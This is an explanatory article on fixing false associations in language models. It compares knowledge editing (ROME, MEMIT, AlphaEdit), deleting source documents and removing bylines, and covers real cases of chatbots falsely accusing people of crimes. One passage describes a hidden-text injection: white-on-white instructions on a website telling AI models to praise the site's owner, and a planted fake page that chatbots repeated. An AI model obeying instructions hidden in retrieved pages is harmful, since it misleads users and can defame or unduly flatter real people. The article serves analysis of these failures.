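# Correcting one false association in a language model: editing the model, deleting the source documents, or removing names from them

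## One false association and three ways to correct it

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is, given some text. It does this using its weights, billions of numbers set during training. As the model processes a very large collection of documents, the corpus, an optimization routine repeatedly adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the words that really came next. Nobody enters facts one by one, so whatever the model can state about a person is a by-product of these adjustments. Much of it reflects which words tend to appear near each other.

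This usually works, since someone whose name often appears near "prime minister" probably is one. But two things can appear together for some other reason, and the model may then learn a spurious association, which is a link that reflects the text but is false of the world. Court reporters are especially vulnerable to this because their names appear on hundreds of stories about other people's crimes. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) describes how Microsoft's Copilot blamed the German court reporter Martin Bernklau for crimes whose trials he had covered.

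A developer who wants to correct such an error can change the weights of the finished model, delete the documents that caused the error and train again, or keep the documents but remove the names that led to it. This section compares the three methods using an invented reporter, Tilda Marrick, who covers the criminal courts for a regional newspaper. Her name appears on 330 pages of the training corpus. Of these, 300 are trial reports under her byline, and 20 describe her as a reporter (staff biographies, a panel announcement). The other 10 are by other people and mention her alongside the crimes she covered, as when a blogger writing about a fraud trial quotes her coverage. None of the pages contains a claim that she committed a crime, but when a user asks whether a court ever convicted her, the model answers that she was convicted of fraud.

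### From co-occurrence to association

Researchers often write an association as a triple of subject, relation and object. The true one here is (Tilda Marrick, occupation, court reporter) and the false one is (Tilda Marrick, convicted of, fraud). But next-word training rewards any pattern that makes the next word easier to guess, whether or not it captures the whole triple. The easiest pattern to learn is that "Marrick" and "fraud" occur in the same documents, which leaves out the relation between them.

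Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, found that a model can learn that two names appear together without learning how they are related. They made up names of countries and cities, invented facts about them (Copperton is the capital of Andoria, Copperton is famous for its lion), wrote each fact in ten different wordings, and trained existing models further on these sentences. Then they divided the probability of "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" by its probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not". A model that had learned the relation should give a ratio far above 1. After this training the ratio stayed close to 1, meaning the city's name was about as likely with the "not" as without it. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, trained the same way, answered every simple question about the facts correctly,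 but got only 58% of multiple-choice questions right, and 39% of those that required combining two facts.

The weights can hold more than this. When Zhang and colleagues conveyed the same facts indirectly, in passages where the right city appeared no more often with its country than the wrong cities did, the multiple-choice score rose to 99% and the two-fact score to 92.5%. So the form of the text matters a great deal, and a corpus in which one name sits in the same slot above 300 crime stories is a form that invites the shortcut. (The experiment used a small amount of text at the end of a model's training. A full corpus states most well-known facts in many more ways, which presumably is why models get so many of them right.)

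In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) estimated how often the shortcut determines the answers of BERT, an early language model whose training text is public. In their example, "Barack Obama was born in", the correct answer is Honolulu, but the place that appears most often with Obama in the training text is Chicago. They also wrote sentences that kept the type of answer but changed the relation, such as "X acquired Y" in place of "X worked for Y", to see whether the prediction changed. They estimated that about 18.5% of the predictions of BERT's base version follow the object that co-occurs most with the subject, regardless of the relation in the sentence. They used existing models and counts without retraining, so the estimate depends on whether they measured every factor that affects both the co-occurrence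 counts and the predictions.

Newer models make the same kind of mistake. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. Among the wrong answers, 20 to 40% named something that shared more Wikipedia pages with the subject than the right answer did. A model might name a film's producer as its director. This is a milder form of Marrick's problem, because the person does have a connection with the film but the model gives the wrong one. For films and songs, the models also tended to give a wrong answer more probability the more pages it shared with the subject. This pattern did not hold for basketball players, whose names rarely appear with their birthplaces.

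A confident tone is therefore no evidence that the answer about Marrick is correct. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, found the same result in a more controlled experiment. They generated 20,000 fictional people, linked surnames to attributes such as birth city with adjustable strength, and trained small models on the biographies. The stronger the link, the worse the standard methods for detecting false answers performed, and the less it helped to train the models to reply "I don't know" about people absent from their training data. Increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help. Those models are tiny by current standards, but the group also tested models including GPT-5 on real questions and found that they were more confident when the names in the question and answer appeared together in more Wikipedia articles.

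### Answers from the weights, from retrieval, or from both

A chatbot can answer from its weights alone or use retrieval, in which the system fetches documents when a user asks something and places them in the model's input. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a benchmark of questions about documents that change over time, writes an answer from the weights alone as a = f(q), where q is the question and f is the model. It writes an answer with retrieval as a = f(q, C), where C is the set of fetched passages. Retrieval changes C without changing f.

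The user often cannot tell in advance which of these will happen. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the chatbot may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also tell it to search. Microsoft says its workplace Copilot turns a prompt into a short query for the Bing search engine, and still answers if an organization has switched web search off. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) measured how often several commercial models searched. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of questions about news from after their training and on 1% of common-knowledge questions, while Mistral Small searched on only a fifth of the news questions. Wording also affected whether models searched. The two that searched selectively did noticeably worse on news questions without a cue such as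 a year or the word "recent", which "Who is Tilda Marrick?" also lacks.

If the system does search and finds her staff biography, the model will probably follow the biography rather than its memorized association. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a sentence contradicting the usual answer before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. If the model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation, the figures fell to about 85% and 84%. Smaller open models can be much less consistent. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran 31 of them on prompts that first assert a false capital and then ask for the capital. Rephrasing the question, for instance as "Of course, the capital of Poland is", changed how often a model fell back on its memorized answer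 by as much as 95 percentage points.

So a search can hide a false association without removing it. ChatGPT had called a Norwegian man a murderer, and it stopped once it began searching the web for people's names. *AI hallucinations* (2025), a statement by the European privacy group noyb, complains that the false data may still be in the model. Deferring to documents can also cause errors. The models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment followed sentences that were false. Even a model with nothing wrong in its weights could search for Marrick, find one of the ten pages that name her beside the crimes, and misread it.

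Some answers combine a fact from the input with a fact from the model's weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which describes a method for writing new facts into a model's weights, includes questions that need two facts in sequence. When a single retrieved sentence supplied the first fact and the weights supplied the second, the model combined them correctly 96% of the time. This is a problem for Marrick when a user pastes in one of her articles and asks whether its author has a criminal record. The article supplies her name, the weights supply the conviction, and nothing in the input contradicts it.

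All three remedies change the model's weights, either directly or through the training text. A trial report deleted from the training corpus is still on the newspaper's website, where a search can find it, so testing whether a remedy worked means questioning the model with retrieval switched off.

### The three remedies applied to 330 pages

Knowledge editing adjusts the weights of a trained model to change one fact or a few. The developer picks the association to replace, then computes and applies an adjustment that makes the model answer "court reporter" where it used to answer with a conviction. The corpus still contains all 330 pages, including the 310 where Marrick's name appears beside crimes. If the company trains its next model on the same corpus, that model starts from the same evidence as the last one.

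In deletion, the developer removes the source documents, which are the training documents that caused the model to learn the association, and trains a new model from the beginning. In Marrick's case, the suspected source documents are the 300 reports. Removing them leaves ten pages that link her to crimes and twenty that call her a reporter. It also removes what the reports say about the trials, including the charges, testimony and verdicts. For some cases, such as a minor burglary in a small town, her report may have been the only account in the corpus.

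The third remedy keeps the reports but removes the bylines. A byline is metadata, information attached to a document, so removing it leaves the account of each trial intact. Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer who wrote the Nieman Lab article, calls this the permanent fix for such errors. When the model is retrained, Marrick's name remains only on the same ten pages and the same twenty. The corpus no longer records who wrote the reports, which is a loss because a byline, read correctly, is evidence that the person named is a reporter. Both ways of changing the corpus remove 300 pieces of true evidence about Marrick's job along with 300 occasions for the mistake.

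| Remedy | What happens to the weights | Pages naming her beside crimes | Pages describing her as a reporter | What the corpus loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 310 | 20 | Nothing |
| Edit the model | Direct change | 310 | 20 | Nothing |
| Delete the 300 reports | New training run | 10 | 20 | The reports' account of the trials |
| Drop the 300 bylines | New training run | 10 | 20 | Who wrote the reports |

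The page counts show what evidence remains, but they don't predict what a model will answer. Even with twenty pages supporting the truth and ten against it, either retrained model could still get Marrick wrong.

The best evidence that such counts matter also shows that they predict a model's accuracy only loosely. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that name both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 25% at around ten such documents to above 55% at around ten thousand. The relationship is very likely causal, because when they trained a smaller model with and without the documents for a sample of questions, accuracy dropped on the questions that had lost many documents. But these are averages over hundreds of questions,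 and even with ten thousand documents BLOOM missed a large share. When the researchers read 300 of the counted documents, only 33% contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% had something relevant. The remaining 40% either mentioned both names without saying anything relevant or had been counted because the software misidentified one of the names.

The last two rows of the table have identical counts, but one model has trained on 300 more crime stories than the other, so the two may not answer alike.

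Deleting the source documents and retraining also provides a standard of comparison, the retrained reference model, which is trained in the same way on the same data minus those documents. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that make an existing model behave like the reference model without having to train the reference model itself. They concede that the reference model may still produce the unwanted answer if other documents carry the same information. For Marrick, those documents would be the ten pages. If the reference model treats them as a criminal record, a method that reproduces its behavior perfectly will count as unlearning even though the resulting model still calls her a convict.

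### Four tests of a correction

At a minimum, a correction should stop the model from answering yes to the original question. Four further tests assess how meaningful that change is.

Generality is whether the correction holds when the question is reworded. A model that now answers the first question correctly should also give the correct answer to "Did a judge ever find Tilda Marrick guilty?"

Locality is whether the correction leaves unrelated answers unchanged. A good test question is close to the correction, such as "Whom did the court convict in the fraud trial that Marrick covered?" The model should still name the defendant after the correction. An edit can fail this test if it also changes what the model says about the defendant. Deletion can fail it if Marrick wrote the only report of the verdict.

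Ripple effects are the changes in related answers that ought to follow when one fact changes. For example, if the model now treats Tilda Marrick as a reporter with no convictions, its answer to "Would Tilda Marrick pass a background check?" should change from no to yes, even though nobody edited that answer directly. *ChainEdit* (2025) credits Cohen and colleagues with the first formal account of ripple effects, and it also uses the term for unwanted side effects. It is clearer to count those under locality, because a method should score higher for making changes that ought to happen and lower for making changes that ought not to.

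Relearning is the return of a removed association during later training. In this case, the model would again generate the false claim that a court convicted Marrick after the company trained it on another year of news. Every remedy carries some risk of this, because Marrick is still working and the new documents may carry her byline. Editing the model carries an additional risk, because the old 300 reports are still in the corpus and a later training run may include them.

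## What happened when companies corrected deployed chatbots

A company that wants its chatbot to stop repeating a falsehood has four options. It can add an output filter, a separate program that blocks or replaces certain answers before the user sees them. It can change which pages the system retrieves. It can change the model's weights, or it can change the training data, which only affects models it trains later. The remedies for Tilda Marrick change the weights or the training data, but in the best-known public cases, companies seem to have changed a filter or the search results.

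Outsiders can't see a chatbot's training data or what the company did to fix an answer. They can only compare the answers before and after the change and guess at the cause from indirect signs, such as how quickly the answer changed and which web pages it cites.

### Martin Bernklau and Copilot

Martin Bernklau, who runs a culture blog, covered trials at the Tübingen district court in southern Germany for decades. In 2024 he typed his name and town into Copilot to see how it would describe his articles. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* reports that the answer described a 54-year-old Martin Bernklau who had confessed in court in a child abuse case. Another answer described him as a 37-year-old drug addict and hostage-taker, according to the transcript of a German television report published by alugha, a video-translation company. When he asked whether he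 was really a convicted father, the reply said it was regrettable that a man with such a past had a family. Copilot also gave his address, his phone number and directions.

Simon Thorne's explanation in Nieman Lab relies on the assumption that Bernklau's articles were "presumably" in the training corpus, but some of the details are better explained by a web search. Bernklau told The Register (*Microsoft Bing Copilot accuses reporter of crimes he covered*, 2024) that Copilot had found a play about a mass murderer on his blog and named him as its author. When he tried the name of a criminal judge he knew, Copilot named the judge as the perpetrator in a sexual abuse case that the judge had decided only a few weeks earlier. Training and releasing a model normally takes months, so the text about that case almost certainly came from a web search.

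The model may therefore have fetched accurate court reports and confused the people in them, with nothing false about Bernklau in its weights. Or the weights and the search results may both have contributed. If the error arose when the model read the search results, removing his bylines from the training data, as Thorne proposes, would not have fixed it.

Bernklau first asked the Tübingen prosecutors to press charges, but they declined because no real person had written the accusations. A second attempt also failed. He then turned to the Bavarian data protection authority, which contacted Microsoft. Microsoft promised to delete the false content, and the accusations disappeared but returned three days later.

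Microsoft said only that it had taken "appropriate and immediate action", so nobody outside the company knows what it changed during those three days. The false answer could have returned because a filter caught only some wordings, or because a change to the search results lasted only until the system next fetched the same articles. Microsoft probably didn't change the model's weights, because they stay fixed until someone replaces them, and it would have taken a second change to bring the false answer back so soon. Bernklau later told The Register that Copilot now seemed to block his name completely, though the answers had been changing "daily, even hourly, for three months". Blocking his name is a crude output filter, because it suppresses true statements about his career along with the false ones.

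By September 2024 Copilot was giving a third kind of answer, which explained the mistake and cleared Bernklau. Thorne describes this as an automatic response that Microsoft had engineered for questions about the case, but that may be wrong. When a reporter from The Decoder asked Copilot about Bernklau for *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*, the answer drew on a report about the affair by the German broadcaster SWR. It also cited several unrelated videos, including one of a footballer singing the national anthem, which nobody would have chosen for a response prepared by hand. Perplexity, a rival company's search chatbot, gave a similar answer based on the same SWR report, without Microsoft's involvement.

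If retrieval produced the new answer, then the news coverage corrected Copilot. Bernklau had hesitated to go public for fear of spreading the slander, but going public may have led to the pages that cleared him. Still, a good answer on one day is weak evidence of a lasting fix. The Register's reporter asked Copilot for a list of his own articles and got invented headlines, then repeated the query later and got links to real articles.

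No court or regulator appears to have published a ruling on Bernklau's case. *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, 2026), a video report for the broadcaster DW, describes him as retired and says his attempt at legal action initially failed. In November 2026, the AI Incident Database's entry *Microsoft Copilot Falsely Accuses Journalist Martin Bernklau of Crimes* still listed only three press reports, all from 2024.

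A civil court, however, answered the question of authorship differently from the Tübingen prosecutors. On May 28, 2026, the Munich regional court held Google directly liable for its AI overviews, the summaries that appear with search results (LG München I, 2026). The overviews had connected a Munich publishing house and one of its companies with scams and subscription traps. They associated the two claimants with a dubious firm, but none of the linked pages made that connection. The court therefore treated the overviews as Google's own statements and reasoned that Google could have checked them against the pages they drew on.

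Google explained its correction in that case no more clearly than Microsoft had. The publisher sent its warning on February 2, and eight days later a search still produced much the same text. Later overviews included an explicit warning not to confuse the publisher with the other firm. Google told the court that a revision "through machine learning" had removed the old text, which could mean a change to the search system, the weights or a filter. It argued that there was no longer any danger of repetition, but LG München I granted most of the injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The ruling is interim and concerns companies, so it doesn't settle what Bernklau could claim. It forbids certain statements without prescribing how Google must prevent them, so Google could comply by using a filter.

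### Kevin Roose and the hidden text

A company tried to fix the answers about Bernklau, while Kevin Roose, a technology reporter for the *New York Times*, changed some of the answers about himself. In 2023 he published an article about a disturbing conversation with Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. The article went viral, and for months afterwards readers sent him screenshots of other chatbots producing hostile text about him. In his later account, excerpted by Longreads, a user asked a version of Meta's Llama 3 how it felt about Roose. The reply ran to several paragraphs and ended with "I hate Kevin Roose." Meta had released that model, which had no connection with Microsoft, more than a year after the Sydney article.

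Roose theorizes that the coverage entered many companies' training data and that their models learned to connect his name with the demise of a prominent chatbot. This is plausible, because the companies train on much of the same web text. But the evidence is largely screenshots that readers thought worth sending, and asking a chatbot for its feelings about someone encourages a dramatic reply. Testing the theory would require a model trained without the Sydney coverage, which nobody outside the companies could build.

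On the advice of AI experts, Roose then put flattering text about himself on his personal website, in white letters on a white background, with coded instructions telling AI models to portray him favorably. The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled* reports that within days, chatbots were praising him and leaving out the negative coverage unless a user asked for it. Roose acknowledges that this may have been a coincidence.

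If his text did cause the change, it almost certainly worked through retrieval. Before a new web page can affect a model's weights, a company has to collect it, include it in a training run, test the resulting model and release it, whereas a search system only has to visit the page. If the new answers had come from changed weights, several companies would have had to retrain on his website in the same few days. The chatbots also still produced the negative material when someone asked for it, so it remained available to them, either in their weights or on the web.

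As a marker, Roose's hidden text also included the claim that he had won a Nobel Peace Prize "for building orphanages on the moon". ChatGPT repeated this but labeled it humorous and untrue. Such an odd claim almost certainly came from his page, which is good evidence that the hidden text reached the model's input. It doesn't establish that the same text produced the praise.

A BBC reporter named Germain later ran a cleaner version of the test, according to Newser's summary. He spent 20 minutes writing a web page about a hot dog championship in South Dakota that never took place. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI overviews were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not. The event had no earlier coverage, so nothing about it could have been in any model's weights.

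Marrick could do something similar by posting a page that says no court has ever convicted her, and chatbots that search the web might give the right answer within a week. But anybody with a grudge against her could also post a page that says a court did. Aravind Srinivas, the head of Perplexity, has compared the fight against such pages to a cat-and-mouse game.

### What OpenAI said it could not correct

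The privacy group noyb has brought two complaints against OpenAI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European law that gives people a right to have false data about them corrected. The first concerned a wrong date of birth. The complaint did not name the person, but Fortune (2024) identified him as Max Schrems, the privacy campaigner behind noyb. He asked OpenAI to correct the date, and the company replied that this was technically impossible. OpenAI offered instead to filter or block the data on certain prompts, according to a report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished. According to heise online, OpenAI's position was that such a block would affect everything about the person, not just the false detail.

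OpenAI also could not say where the date came from, according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024). This is a serious obstacle to deleting the source documents, since a company has to find them first. OpenAI has since offered a form for requesting removal of personal data. In *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form*, The Decoder expected the form to limit the damage but not solve the problem.

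In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message when it was about to print the name Brian Hood or Jonathan Turley. The legal scholar Christakis, writing about AI hallucinations, cites press reports that Hood, an Australian mayor, prepared to sue over ChatGPT's statements about him, and that ChatGPT had linked Turley, a law professor, to sexual harassment. The block also applied to anyone else with those names.

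A filter is useful as a stopgap because it works at once, takes little work to set up, and can stop a seriously damaging sentence while engineers look for a better solution. But a filter on "Tilda Marrick" would also block the correct answer to "Who covered the fraud trial?", so it fails the locality test badly. It may also fail on generality, because a user who misspells her name or asks about "the reporter at the fraud trial" could get past the filter and still get the old association.

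The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile or criminal record. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and was serving 21 years in prison (quoted in full in noyb, 2025). The answer correctly stated that he has three sons and that his home town is Trondheim, and noyb calls the age gap it gave between the boys "eerily similar" to the real one.

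Nobody has explained where ChatGPT's story about Holmen came from. noyb could not find out, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* also calls its origin unclear. No known text puts Holmen's name beside a murder, whereas Bernklau's name did appear beside crimes. The model may have assembled the story from general patterns in Norwegian crime reporting. If so, there would be no source documents to delete and no byline to remove.

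Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a template reply. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, noyb credits ChatGPT's web search with ending the murder story. Web search came in a general product update that had nothing to do with Holmen, so the change was probably in retrieval. noyb wants more than web search and has asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and to "fine-tune" the model, which means training it further so that its weights change.

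It is unsettled whether the law requires that much. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the data protection authorities in Hamburg and the United Kingdom focus more on AI systems' outputs than on the models' internal workings. By that standard, a filter or a successful web search might be enough. noyb filed the complaint in Norway and argued that OpenAI's Dublin office was too minor to give Ireland jurisdiction, but by June 2025 the Irish regulator had taken the lead. In November 2026, 20 months after the filing, noyb still listed the case as pending.

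## How an edit rewrites one association in the weights

noyb wants OpenAI to change the model's weights, and the obvious way to do that is to train the model a little further on a corrected sentence. Unfortunately this also changes answers about other people. When Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried it on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the model came to prefer the new answer on nearly 90% of prompts about similar subjects, for whom it was wrong. They proposed computing the change with a formula instead. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), alters a single matrix of weights, and later methods such as MEMIT and AlphaEdit build on it.

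### The feed-forward layer as a memory

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. A transformer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. Every layer then adds two things to each hidden state. Attention adds information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part adds the result of a calculation on that token's own state. In this calculation, a first matrix and a simple nonlinear function turn the state into a list of activations, k, and a second matrix, W, turns the activations into an output, v:

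v = W k

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) suggested reading this as a lookup, in which each activation responds to some pattern in the text and the matching part of W makes the words that usually follow that pattern more likely. Meng and colleagues treat the whole list k as one key and the whole output v as one value. At the end of "Tilda Marrick", k is the model's representation of the reporter at that layer, and v is the information the layer retrieves about her.

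W is a single grid of numbers that has to give roughly the right value for every subject's key. It has no separate entry for Marrick, as the word "memory" might suggest, so a change that alters her value will probably alter another subject's too. Most of the mathematics of editing is about keeping these unintended changes small.

### Choosing the layer by causal tracing

A large model has dozens of these matrices, and ROME changes one. To choose which one, Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing, an experiment that runs the model three times on the same prompt.

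In the first run the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while the researchers record every hidden state. In the second they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely. In the third they keep the noise but restore one hidden state to its value from the first run, and let the rest of the calculation proceed. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state carried information the answer depends on. The size of the recovery is the state's indirect effect:

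indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one state restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

They did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, already got right. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of the lost percentage points. States just before the answer also had strong effects, which is unsurprising, but nobody had previously reported the effect at the end of the name.

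They restored the feed-forward outputs and the attention outputs separately at that token. The feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6. They had to restore ten neighboring layers at a time to see this, because restoring one layer's feed-forward output did almost nothing. The experiment therefore points to a band of layers in the first half of the model, and the choice of one matrix within that band is partly a matter of convenience. The last token also isn't always decisive, since the model relied on "Mitsubishi" for Mitsubishi Electric.

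### Deriving the ROME update

A developer who wants to edit Marrick's occupation first needs her key and a new value to go with it.

The key, k∗, is the list of activations at the last token of her name. These vary a little with the preceding words, so ROME averages them over 50 short random texts that end in the name. To find the new value, v∗, an optimizer starts with the layer's current output and adjusts the numbers until the model, given the adjusted output in place of the original, completes "Tilda Marrick works as a" with "court reporter". The optimization also penalizes any change in how the model continues "Tilda Marrick is a", to preserve the model's other associations with her. For Marrick, this penalty could work against the correction, because the false association might also appear in the model's continuation of that prompt.

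The remaining task is to change W so that it gives v∗ for k∗ and changes as little as possible for everything else. Four more symbols are needed:

- K is a matrix whose columns are the keys from a large sample of other text. Meng and colleagues used Wikipedia.
- C = K Kᵀ is a square matrix that summarizes how strongly those keys point in each direction. (The ᵀ means swapping rows and columns.)
- D is the change to W, which the developer wants to find.
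- r = v∗ − W k∗ is the gap between the new value and the one W gives now.

The outputs for the sampled keys change by D K. The developer therefore chooses the D that minimizes the sum of the squared entries of D K, subject to (W + D) k∗ = v∗, or equivalently D k∗ = r.

This is a least-squares problem with a constraint, and Lagrange multipliers solve it. Collect the multipliers in a vector L, one for each number in r, and minimize

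½ ‖D K‖² − Lᵀ (D k∗ − r)

Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives

D C = L (k∗)ᵀ

C is symmetric, so multiplying both sides on the right by its inverse gives

D = L (C⁻¹ k∗)ᵀ

The constraint now fixes L. Putting this D into D k∗ = r gives L × ((C⁻¹ k∗)ᵀ k∗) = r, and the part in the outer brackets is a single number, so

L = (v∗ − W k∗) / ((C⁻¹ k∗)ᵀ k∗)

The edited matrix is W + L (C⁻¹ k∗)ᵀ. (Meng and colleagues start from the assumption that W is already the best least-squares fit of old keys to old values, and arrive at the same formula.)

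D is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, which makes it a rank-one matrix and gives the method its name. For any other key k′, the edit changes the output by L × ((C⁻¹ k∗)ᵀ k′). The second factor is a single number, so every subject's value moves along the same line as Marrick's, and only the distance and the sign differ. If an edit makes her more of a court reporter, it also makes other people more or less of one.

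### A case small enough to do by hand

Real keys have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect. Let C be the identity matrix, meaning that the sampled keys use both directions equally and independently. Let Marrick's key be k∗ = (1, 0) and the key for the defendant in the fraud trial be k′ = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and they overlap because the two names appear in similar stories.

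With these numbers, (C⁻¹ k∗)ᵀ k∗ = 1, so L = r and the update is D = r (1, 0). Marrick's value moves by 1 × r, as intended. The defendant's value moves by (1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8) r = 0.6 r, or 60% as much toward "court reporter". Whether the model then gives a wrong answer about him depends on how strongly it favored the right answer before the edit.

The matrix C can reduce this shift. If the sample contains the defendant's key one extra time, C becomes the identity plus k′(k′)ᵀ, and the same formula shifts the output for his key by 0.37 r. With nine extra copies instead of one, the shift is 0.09 r. ROME therefore protects a key more the more often it appears in the sample, but never completely.

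AlphaEdit makes the protection absolute, at least on paper. In a simplified form, it subtracts from the row (1, 0) the part that points along k′:

(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The defendant now moves by 0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0. But Marrick moves by only 0.64 r, because part of her edit was in the direction that the projection removed. Dividing by 0.64 restores her full edit and gives the row (1, −0.75), whose length is 1.25, a quarter more than before the projection.

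| Update | Marrick, (1, 0) | Defendant, (0.6, 0.8) | A third person, (0, 1) | Size of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME: r (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Projected: r (0.64, −0.48) | 0.64 | 0 | −0.48 | 0.8 |
| Projected and rescaled: r (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 | −0.75 | 1.25 |

ROME's update did not affect the third person, but the rescaled update, which protects the defendant, shifts the third person by three quarters of the change to Marrick, in the opposite direction. Protecting the third person as well would leave no direction in which to edit Marrick. This conflict can also arise in a real model because, although it has far more directions available, it has far more people to protect.

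### MEMIT and AlphaEdit at full size

A company with one Marrick probably has thousands, since every busy court reporter, judge and expert witness is at risk of the same mistake. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to many facts at once and tested it on batches of up to 10,000. Their method, MEMIT, stacks the keys of the facts to edit as the columns of a matrix K₁ and the corresponding gaps as the columns of R, and computes

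D = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁ K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ has the same role as C in ROME, but it is multiplied by a weight that sets how much the old associations count against the new ones. ROME hits its one target exactly. MEMIT minimizes the sum of the errors on new and old facts, so it may miss a target if hitting it would increase the other errors too much. In the small example, with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT would move Marrick's value only halfway to its target.

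MEMIT also spreads the edit across several layers, which are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds the hidden state that layer 8 would need to produce for the model to give the new answer. Then it edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between the current state and that one, layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which supplies the rest. It recomputes the keys after each step, because a change to one layer alters what the later layers receive.

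*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) added the projection. The method collects keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, finds the directions that those keys use noticeably, and builds a matrix P that removes these directions from the update. Removing every direction the keys use would leave their outputs unchanged, but some keys have a small component in nearly every direction. The method therefore sets a threshold and lets the update use the directions that fall below it. Within those directions, it fits the new facts while penalizing large updates and changes to earlier edits.

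The projection seems to do less than its mathematics suggests. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that P was almost equal to the identity matrix in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, since only a few dozen directions exceeded the default threshold. When they switched P off and kept the penalty on the size of the update, the results barely changed over most of the range they tried. Weakening the penalty made performance collapse. A stricter threshold protected other facts better, but the edits failed more often. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) gives the same explanation as the small example, that the edited subject's key overlaps with the protected directions, so removing them weakens the edit.

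The guarantee is therefore a poor reason to trust AlphaEdit, though the method can still work. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced its main scores on the original models and found it stable up to 3,000 successive edits, with a decline after about 5,000. For Marrick, the sample of 100,000 Wikipedia facts is a further problem. The people whose keys most resemble hers are probably colleagues at a regional newspaper and defendants in local trials, and few of them will appear in it.

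### Whether it matters where the model recalls the fact

ROME is based on the idea that causal tracing can find where a model recalls a fact, and that the edit should be made there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this reasoning by tracing 652 facts in GPT-J and trying to edit each one at several layers. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, edits worked slightly less well on facts with stronger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

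Those percentages are a little less striking than they look. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so the difference between the last layer and the others probably accounts for much of the variation. But the conclusion also held with a second dataset, a second model, other editing methods and other measures of success. It held even when the aim was to erase a fact, where knowing the location ought to help most.

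Some later studies found more agreement between tracing and editing. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that take spoken input, found that edits worked better at the layers and word positions with stronger tracing effects. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In both tracing and editing, the last token of the subject and the early and middle layers mattered most, as they do in ordinary models. The two ranges of layers overlapped only partly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing them.

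These results are averages over many facts, so they conflict with those of Hase and colleagues less than they appear to. On average, tracing identifies a region where edits tend to work, and Hase and colleagues credit it with drawing attention to the last token of the subject's name. But tracing does not show which layer is best to edit for a particular fact, and it may not give a stable result even for one fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded.

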